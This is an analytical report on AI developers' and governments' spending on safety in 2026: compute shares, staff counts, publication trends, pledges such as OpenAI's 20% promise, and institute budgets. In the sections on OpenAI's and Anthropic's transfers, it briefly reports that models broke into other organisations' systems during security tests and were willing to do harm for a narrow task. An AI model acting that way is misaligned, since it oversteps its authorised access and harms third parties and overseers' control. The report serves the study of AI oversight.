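The proportion at Anthropic is harder to work out because the company was growing fast. Its headcount rose from roughly 2,000 to 5,300 in the year to September 2026. If the figure for March was somewhere between the two, 119 people would have made up between 2% and 6% of its staff. Anthropic's share could therefore be below the average for the four companies taken together, or high enough to make it look much more committed to safety than they are.

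These counts can be too high or too low because outsiders have to rely on job titles and on what companies and their employees disclose. An engineer who builds monitoring systems may not have "safety" in their job title, while a member of a safety team may spend much of the week making the product more useful. Ten engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety do as much safety work as two full-time staff, but a count by title will record either ten people or none.

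Safety's 3.4% of staff isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% of research compute, because the staff total includes salespeople, lawyers and other staff who don't do research. The lower staff share therefore doesn't show that safety teams are short of people rather than chips. If only a third of the 11,000 staff did research (an invented proportion), and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety would have about 10% of the researchers. That would fit better with Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

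Headcount is also becoming a weaker guide to how much work gets done. Now that AI agents do some of the research, a safety researcher with a lot of compute can run far more experiments than one without it. Two companies with the same number of safety staff could therefore do very different amounts of safety research.

### Counts of publications

Outsiders can also measure safety work by counting published research, which, unlike a staff count, can go back several years. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), posted on a personal website in January, looked at 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The author had a language model read each title and estimate how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then classed each publication as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to estimate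 how safety's share had changed.

The share of publications devoted to safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. This surprised the author, because people who work on AI safety generally regard Anthropic as the company that devotes the most to it. The author concluded that this reputation rests mostly on work from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

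The evidence for that conclusion is thin. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying a single post would move the safety share in an average year by about 17 percentage points. For Anthropic, with about 17 posts a year, it would move by about 6 points. A post's title can also give the wrong impression of its content. The count gives every post equal weight, although one may report a year's work by a large team and another a small experiment.

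Safety's share of a company's publications can fall even if its safety research does not. The author acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may simply have begun to publish more. If a company published ten safety papers and ten others one year, then twelve safety papers and thirty others the next, safety's share would drop from 50% to 29% even though the number of safety papers grew. Companies may also withhold some safety work because it would help attackers or competitors. Publication counts are therefore a better measure of what a company chooses to make public than of what it spends.

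### What is known about the other companies

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety spending can't be estimated the way Anthropic's can. OpenAI has disclosed its monitoring overhead, but that is a running cost with an unknown total. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so each percentage point spent on safety would come to $500 million, which is more than the illustration above gives for half a year of Anthropic's safety research.

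Even if Google DeepMind published the percentage of its computing power that goes to safety, the amount would be uncertain. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its chips, a 5% share could be anywhere from 50,000 to 125,000 H100 equivalents. The person who compiled the publication count thinks DeepMind's index reflects how researchers spend their time better than the other companies' blogs do, because it lists papers rather than selected announcements. Some DeepMind safety researchers known to the compiler report more difficulty than others in getting resources or permission to publish. If this secondhand account from unnamed researchers is accurate, the count would understate DeepMind's safety research and overstate how well the company supports it.

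The evidence on Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers is weaker still. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* leaves them out, partly because they lack a convenient list of publications. It does report that people in AI safety tend to rank Anthropic as the most committed to safety, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then Meta and SpaceXAI, and finally the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba. This ranking reflects reputation and didn't match the publication trends very well for the companies the paper covers, so it is weak evidence about the others.

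Denain and Wu's estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax do not separate out safety research. A company that publishes little or reports no safety spending may still do safety work, or it may do none. Audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would show which is the case, if the companies used the same definition of safety work.

The table lists the main figures with the totals they refer to.

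| Figure | Date | Denominator | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% for safety | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic's AI research and development compute | Anthropic |
| About 12% for safety, on the likelier reading | 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic's compute for AI-driven research | Anthropic; EconoTimes reads the figure differently |
| At least 73% outside paying customers | 2026 | One frontier lab's compute spending | Gan, from the lab's accounts |
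| About $0.39 billion, or 4.4%, for safety | January–June 2026 | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense | Illustration combining Anthropic's and Gan's figures |
| 373 safety staff, or at most 3.4% | March 2026 | More than 11,000 staff at four developers | Glass.ai |
| 119 safety staff, or 32% | March 2026 | The 373 safety staff at the four developers | Glass.ai |
| Safety's share of publications rising | 2016–2025 | 59 OpenAI blog posts | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* |
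| Safety's share of publications falling | 2021–2025 | 86 Anthropic blog posts | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* |
| Safety's share of publications rising slightly | 2023–2025 | 233 Google DeepMind papers | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* |

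## Promised shares, and the transfers of 2026

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised one safety programme 20% of the compute it had secured by that date. This is the industry's best-known promise of a share for safety, and the argument over whether OpenAI kept it has continued since the programme ended. In the first half of 2026, several developers loosened other safety commitments. After a series of security failures that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff and compute towards safety.

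### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI set up the programme, called Superalignment, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The OpenAI researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. The plan depended on chips, so a promise of compute was more useful to them than a promise of money or jobs would have been.

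In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Read literally, that is a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Later accounts often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which is a much bigger promise because the company's compute kept growing.

Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was worth $5 billion (an invented figure). A fifth of it would be $1 billion, or $250 million a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. The table compares that annual amount with OpenAI's compute spending, using Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and Greg Brockman's testimony for the later years.

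| Year | Compute spending | $250 million as a share of it | A fifth of that year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | 3.7% | $1.4 billion |
| 2025 | about $16.7 billion | 1.5% | $3.3 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (expected) | 0.5% | $10 billion |

In this example OpenAI could have kept its promise to the letter while the programme's share of its compute fell to half a percent.

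By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep even the literal version of its promise while the team existed. Fortune reported in May 2024 that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its compute never came close to 20%. The New Yorker's 2026 profile of Sam Altman put the team's share at 1–2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* says the profile drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, so the figure deserves some weight, although OpenAI has published nothing to confirm or refute it.

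The two percentages can be compared directly only if they refer to the same total, in which case the team got a tenth or a twentieth of what OpenAI had promised. If the 1–2% is a share of all the compute OpenAI used in 2024, it comes to $68–136 million, between a quarter and a little over half of the $250 million due that year in the example. The shortfall would still be large, but its size depends on how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which the company did not disclose.

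Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its wider research.

After several US senators asked that July whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier, but the new promise was larger because it was no longer limited to compute secured by July 2023. It was also easier to keep, since the compute could go to any safety effort. Under a broad definition of safety, OpenAI could count monitoring and perhaps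 some of the training on human feedback that it would have done anyway.

Other parts of the original wording were just as hard to check, and nobody outside the company had the job of checking any of it. "Secured" could mean chips OpenAI was already using, or it could include capacity a supplier had agreed to deliver later. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule, so it could have answered any complaint before July 2027 by saying that most of the compute was still to come. It also did not say whether it would count chips by number or by computing power, and a fifth of the chips provides much less than a fifth of the computing power if they are the oldest ones.

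Altman has since acknowledged that he differs from the people the pledge was meant to reassure. He told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", and defended his changes of mind by saying that his field changes extremely quickly. Rapid change is a fair reason to revise a research plan, but it is also a reason for outsiders to give little weight to a four-year promise that only the company can interpret.

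### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not adequate for them. The company did not promise safety a fixed share of its resources. Such a commitment restricts capability work only when safety work falls behind, but the restriction is then severe.

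Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument. He adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that he believes powerful AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop".

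The user RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on this reasoning in a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops the technology quickly, and about a 60% chance when anyone else in the race does, then Anthropic stopping alone is a bad bet, even for someone who finds a 20% chance of disaster appalling.

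The comparison assumes that Anthropic's presence determines who gets there first but not how fast everyone goes. If a rival would arrive first anyway, Anthropic gives up much less by stopping. If its presence speeds up all the companies, both probabilities might be higher without it. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company can build AI safely, or of how it would find out if it couldn't. The 2023 policy tied a pause to conditions written in advance, whereas the promise to stop relies on the judgement of people who would have a lot to lose by stopping.

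### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some made the promise depend on what competitors did. The index's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

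The institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each heading. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table gives the overall grades and those for the two areas closest to the promises described above. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling far more capable systems and its research on how to control them.

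| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
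| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used more outside testers. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which suggests that a company can improve its overall grade by being open about a problem it has made little progress on.

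These grades are informed opinions, and the reviewers were not a neutral sample. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, did not answer the survey, so some low grades may partly reflect missing answers. None of this affects the finding about pause promises, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

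The index has headings for safety research and for support of outside researchers, but none for the share of compute, staff or money that goes to safety, so it can't show how much any company spends. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the events that led companies to move resources.

### What OpenAI moved

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI later said it had restarted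 that run on 28 August.

OpenAI's explanations have varied. Fortune reported that the company told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 8 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused some training in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Both statements could be true, since OpenAI may have planned the safeguards earlier and paused training because the break-in made them urgent.

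A pause in training does not by itself add anything to safety research. OpenAI spends almost $1 billion a week on compute, according to Brockman's figure for 2026. If the paused training normally used a tenth of that (an invented share), a two-week pause would free about $190 million worth of compute, which OpenAI could use for other capability experiments or for customers. The pause gave safety staff time, and its value depends on what they finished before training resumed.

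OpenAI stopped work again in the autumn. The Associated Press reported in late September that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over what KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes as safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Halting the release was more costly than the August pause because customers were waiting to buy the model. It also suggests that two weeks of repairs in August had not been enough.

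*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Two figures for that shift circulate, mostly in reposts of interviews, and both need caution. One is that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. The other, attributed to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, is that it shifted 5–10% of its compute to safety.

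If the engineering figure is right, the move was large and probably slowed work on products. The engineers moved into security, which counts as safety spending only under the broad definition and would do little to make the next model less likely to try to escape. Much of the security work is also temporary, so managers can send most of the engineers back once the systems are secure.

If Chen's figure is accurate and refers to all of OpenAI's compute, it would matter more. At the 2026 rate of spending, 5–10% would be $2.5–5 billion a year, several times the illustrative figure given earlier for Anthropic's safety research. But some of it might be monitoring. At the 20% overhead OpenAI estimated, monitoring alone would account for the whole shift if the covered inference took up 25–50% of the company's compute. That proportion is high but not absurd, because reinforcement learning consists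 largely of running the model repeatedly, and OpenAI counts those runs as inference to be monitored. The shift could therefore be anything from a big expansion of safety research to the compute needed to run new monitoring.

The monitoring is the most clearly lasting of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI made it a condition of certain training and testing for its most capable models, so its cost should grow with that work unless the company relaxes the rule or makes monitoring cheaper.

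OpenAI has also reorganised some of its safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that specialists in biological and cyber risks joined the teams that build the models. The article reasonably argues that warnings filed with a separate risk team can go unheeded, and that many security organisations have put their analysts next to the engineers for that reason. OpenAI gave much the same explanation when it dissolved the Superalignment team. But both moves make safety resources harder to track. A team with its own name and leader can complain in public when it runs short, while staff spread across product teams are harder to count and their managers may have other priorities.

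David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, thinks these changes treat symptoms. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued in The Atlantic that the company guarantees failures by waiting for problems to appear before fixing them. He wants it to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in backup protections before an accident. OpenAI's main transfers followed the break-in, which fits his description. But his criticism is about habits, and a company could still have bad habits if it spent a much larger share on safety.

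### What Anthropic moved

Anthropic at first saw no need to pause, as Constantin reported on 19 August. At the end of the month, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took the incidents more seriously and blamed them on poor operational security and two alignment problems: its models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, but the main training of its models continued.

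Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown in September, but the only step it committed Anthropic to take alone was admitting independent evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) described this as a serious measure but observed that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that every proposal to slow down depended on other companies or governments.

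Amodei answered part of that criticism on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary.

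The company is also moving people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders.

That makes at least about 120 people, a little over 2% of Anthropic's staff at the end of September. But Glass.ai had counted only 119 safety staff at the company in March, so the transfers could roughly double that number if Glass.ai would classify the new jobs as safety. The people are also coming from the teams that train and run the models, so capability research is losing some of the staff who would be hardest to replace. Anthropic has not said how many will do alignment research and how many will do security, though, and a hundred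 more security engineers would not change the narrow safety share.

Transferring people may also move less work than it used to. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. If Anthropic is similar, a researcher who moves to alignment without a matching allowance of compute loses access to most of that agent work. The published accounts of the transfers give no compute figure alongside the staff numbers. Anthropic's next measurement of its safety share could supply one, provided it uses the same counting rules as the July estimate.

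Some of the security work should last whatever happens to the staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also intends to replace outside software with its own. All this protects the company's trade secrets, so it has a commercial reason to do the work as well.

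Two other changes more directly affect alignment and the pace of capability research. Before using a major new algorithm in training, Anthropic now assesses whether it would make a model less safe or harder to monitor, which could lead the company to give up a useful technique. It has also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. As Lotz describes it, the rule doesn't cover safety research, so alignment staff could have the best available model to themselves for two weeks. The wait is experimental, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei would like the law to require.

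### How much the six weeks cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay may lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

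However, delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks may not delay the finished model by as much, because Anthropic could shorten a later stage or use more chips at once. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes asked whether the announcement was "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend its time and compute on their later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that faking such a public claim would be dangerous because somebody inside the company would probably expose it. RogerDearnaley argued that critics were overlooking the staff transfers, which are costly and harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

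If customers still wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, the company could serve them with the chips it would have used for pretraining. The delay would then bring in money in the short run but reduce the company's lead. Anthropic could also use the chips for alignment experiments. Amodei says the time is for alignment and security, but that leaves open how the company would use the chips.

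ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day the delay was announced. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh. One day's rise proves little, because the essay covered much more than the delay and other news also affects share prices, but it does weaken the claim that the delay was an obvious financial sacrifice.

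Critics had suspected commercial motives since the September essay. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, describes responses ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the view that slowing down was nowhere near enough. The marketing explanation fits the November delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after selling its shares on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. An announcement before the sale would have made more sense if the aim was to impress investors, although the founders still own shares and still need customers and recruits.

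Amodei is open about the benefits of a good reputation. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this account the strategy works through self-interest, so the fact that Anthropic gains from a transfer doesn't mean the transfer is fake. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real and usually good. He objects that the standard Anthropic sets for others is "still woefully inadequate", and that Anthropic reaches the front, where its example counts most, by racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race as well.

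The independent evaluators inside Anthropic are best placed to settle some of these questions. With access to the company's records, they could see what the chips were used for between November and January and how many of the transferred staff were still doing safety work six months later. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has so far given them less access than an employee would have, partly to protect its intellectual property.

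## Money and people outside the companies

Governments, charities and private donors also pay for work on AI safety and governance. Their budgets are small compared with the developers', and public bodies document their spending much better than developers do. The figures are still easy to misread, because the press may use "funding" for an annual budget, a multi-year total or a request that no parliament has approved.

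### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government announced in November 2023, is still one of the largest public bodies of its kind. It tests leading AI systems before their release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and carries out and funds safety research. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at about 100, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

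The institute has an annual budget of about £66 million ($88 million), according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £240 million for the institute in June 2025. That review fixed day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so this is £60–80 million a year. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million without stating a period, but it must be a total over several years because it is more than five times the annual budget.

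In the autumn of 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money either. If we assume it is spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, about 60% of the present budget. Little of it can have been available to spend by December.

The institute's £120 million was part of a package for AI security worth more than £415 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the industry association techUK. The rest includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. Most of that pays for using AI to defend the country rather than making AI itself safer. An exception is the £40 million that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists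 for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

Salaries are probably a fairly small part of the institute's budget. The New York Times reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. If 100 people earned that much, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. Pensions and senior salaries would add to this, but a large part of the budget must go to other things, such as computing, contractors and grants.

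The grants include the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that the Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects and that new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If all the money went to those 60 projects, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. Adding the £27 million to the institute's budget would overstate public spending, because it would count the institute's own contribution twice and treat the partners' money as public.

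### The US testing centre

The US government spends much less on its equivalent, although most of the leading developers are American. The centre opened as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff test American and foreign models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

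FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. A letter from members of Congress, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also treats the $10 million as a fixed allocation. However, the spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets a ceiling of "up to $10,000,000". The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

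Press comparisons with the UK differ, probably because of the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The UK's $88 million is 5.9 times an American budget of $15 million and 8.8 times one of $10 million.

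Several proposals would raise the centre's budget. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would increase it from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure.

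To work out a budget for the centre, IFP listed the centre's tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan, estimated the staff each would need, and added support staff, contractors and compute. It estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The larger budget implies about $6 million for compute, since IFP sets compute at 8% of staff and overhead costs. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in less than an hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

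IFP also claims that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share of government spending. That looks too high, because US federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, and four times the institute's $88 million is about $350 million.

| Body | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million | One year | Annual budget |
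| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Three to four years | Allocated in June 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Not stated | Announced in autumn 2026 |
| US centre | up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Approved by Congress |
| US centre | $10 million | Fiscal 2025–26 | Loan |
| US centre | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested by the president |
| US centre | $20 million | Each year | Proposed in a House bill |

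Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in late November. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Energy Department was running on 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December. ABC News still reported the testing centre's allocation as $10 million that month.

### The EU AI Office and other institutes

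The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission has said the office employs more than 125 people, but many of them promote the use of AI or coordinate research funding rather than check frontier models, so the total is a poor basis for comparison with the British institute's 100.

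The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to Britain's. The announced budgets are modest. In 2024 Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and in 2025 Australia promised A$29.9 million.

### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It publishes a database of its grants, so outsiders can separate technical research from policy work, though they have to decide how to classify grants for training and recruiting new researchers. In February 2025 it invited applications for technical safety research, excluding governance work, and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months.

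In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised far more, committing $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI risks. It did not set a deadline or say how it would divide the money. If a tenth went to resilience over ten years (both invented figures), that would be $250 million a year, nearly three times the British institute's annual budget. If most of it went to medicine, the effect on AI safety could be slight. Counting the full $25 billion as safety philanthropy would therefore be a serious error.

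### Election money

Donors also spend money to influence who writes the rules for AI. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 US elections by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million through an affiliated nonprofit and a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

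The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by technology executives and investors. It had more than $31 million left at the end of June and has supported more than 40 candidates. Curi does not report how much it had spent, so the two sides' spending can't be compared. But she writes that groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

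Company money has also gone to the side that favours regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. Curi does not state whether the $48 million includes any of this money.

Election spending is governance work only in a loose sense. The $48 million is nearly five times the American testing centre's annual appropriation, but none of it will pay for testing models. It could still be the best-spent money in the field if it leads to a good law, or it could achieve nothing if the favoured candidates lose or forget the issue. Adding it to research grants in a single total would make safety research look better funded than it is in every election year.

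### How many people and papers

Estimates of the whole field's size depend on who counts as a safety researcher. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance. For 2022, he had estimated about 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. He listed the organisations he knew to work on safety, including companies, and estimated how many people each had. This method misses people at organisations he had not heard of and professors who spend part of their time on the subject.

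Companies employ a large part of this workforce. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four developers, which would be about a third of McAleese's count of 1,100, although the two counts differ in date and method. People who work on governance are harder to count because they can include civil servants, lawyers and campaigners, few of whom work only on AI.

Safety research makes up only a small share of AI publications, however. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2024 that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, reported that year that about 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022 was related to safety, or about 30,000 articles, which it identified with an automated classifier.

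That is about 5,000 articles a year. If the 400 people in McAleese's estimate for 2022 had written them all, they would have averaged more than 12 each. The observatory almost certainly used a much broader definition of safety research, which may include work on making image classifiers more reliable. The share of AI research that deals with catastrophic risks is therefore probably much lower than 2%.

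The publication figures are also old for such a fast-growing field. They cover the years before most companies had built the agents that caused the incidents of 2026. Like the counts of company publications, they give every paper equal weight and leave out unpublished work.

### Where the headline ratios come from

People who think AI safety is neglected often express the imbalance between capability and safety work as a ratio, such as 100 to 1 or 10,000 to 1. Many of these ratios circulate without a source, and some appear only on websites written by language models. A reader can still work out what would have to be counted on each side to produce them.

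| Safety side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of Anthropic's research compute, one week of July 2026 | The remaining 94% | 1 to 16 |
| 373 safety staff at four developers, March 2026 | About 10,600 other staff | 1 to 28 |
| 1–3% of AI publications, 2024 estimate | The remaining 97–99% | between 1 to 32 and 1 to 99 |
| UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, $88 million | Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2026, $720–740 billion | about 1 to 8,300 |
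| US testing centre's annual budget, $10 million | The same capital spending | about 1 to 73,000 |

The low end of the publication estimate gives a ratio near 100 to 1. This is a fair comparison of papers, but it does not show that companies spend a hundred dollars on capability for each dollar they spend on safety.

If capital spending in 2026 were 10,000 times safety spending, total safety spending would be about $73 million. That is less than the British institute's budget alone, and far less than the $0.3–0.5 billion in the earlier illustration of Anthropic's safety compute over six months. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 must therefore leave out almost all safety research inside the companies, or define safety so narrowly that little of that research counts.

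Safety budgets outside the companies pay mainly for people and grants, whereas the companies' capital spending pays for buildings and chips. Comparing the two would give a large ratio even if every AI researcher in the world worked on safety, because building data centres costs more than paying researchers.

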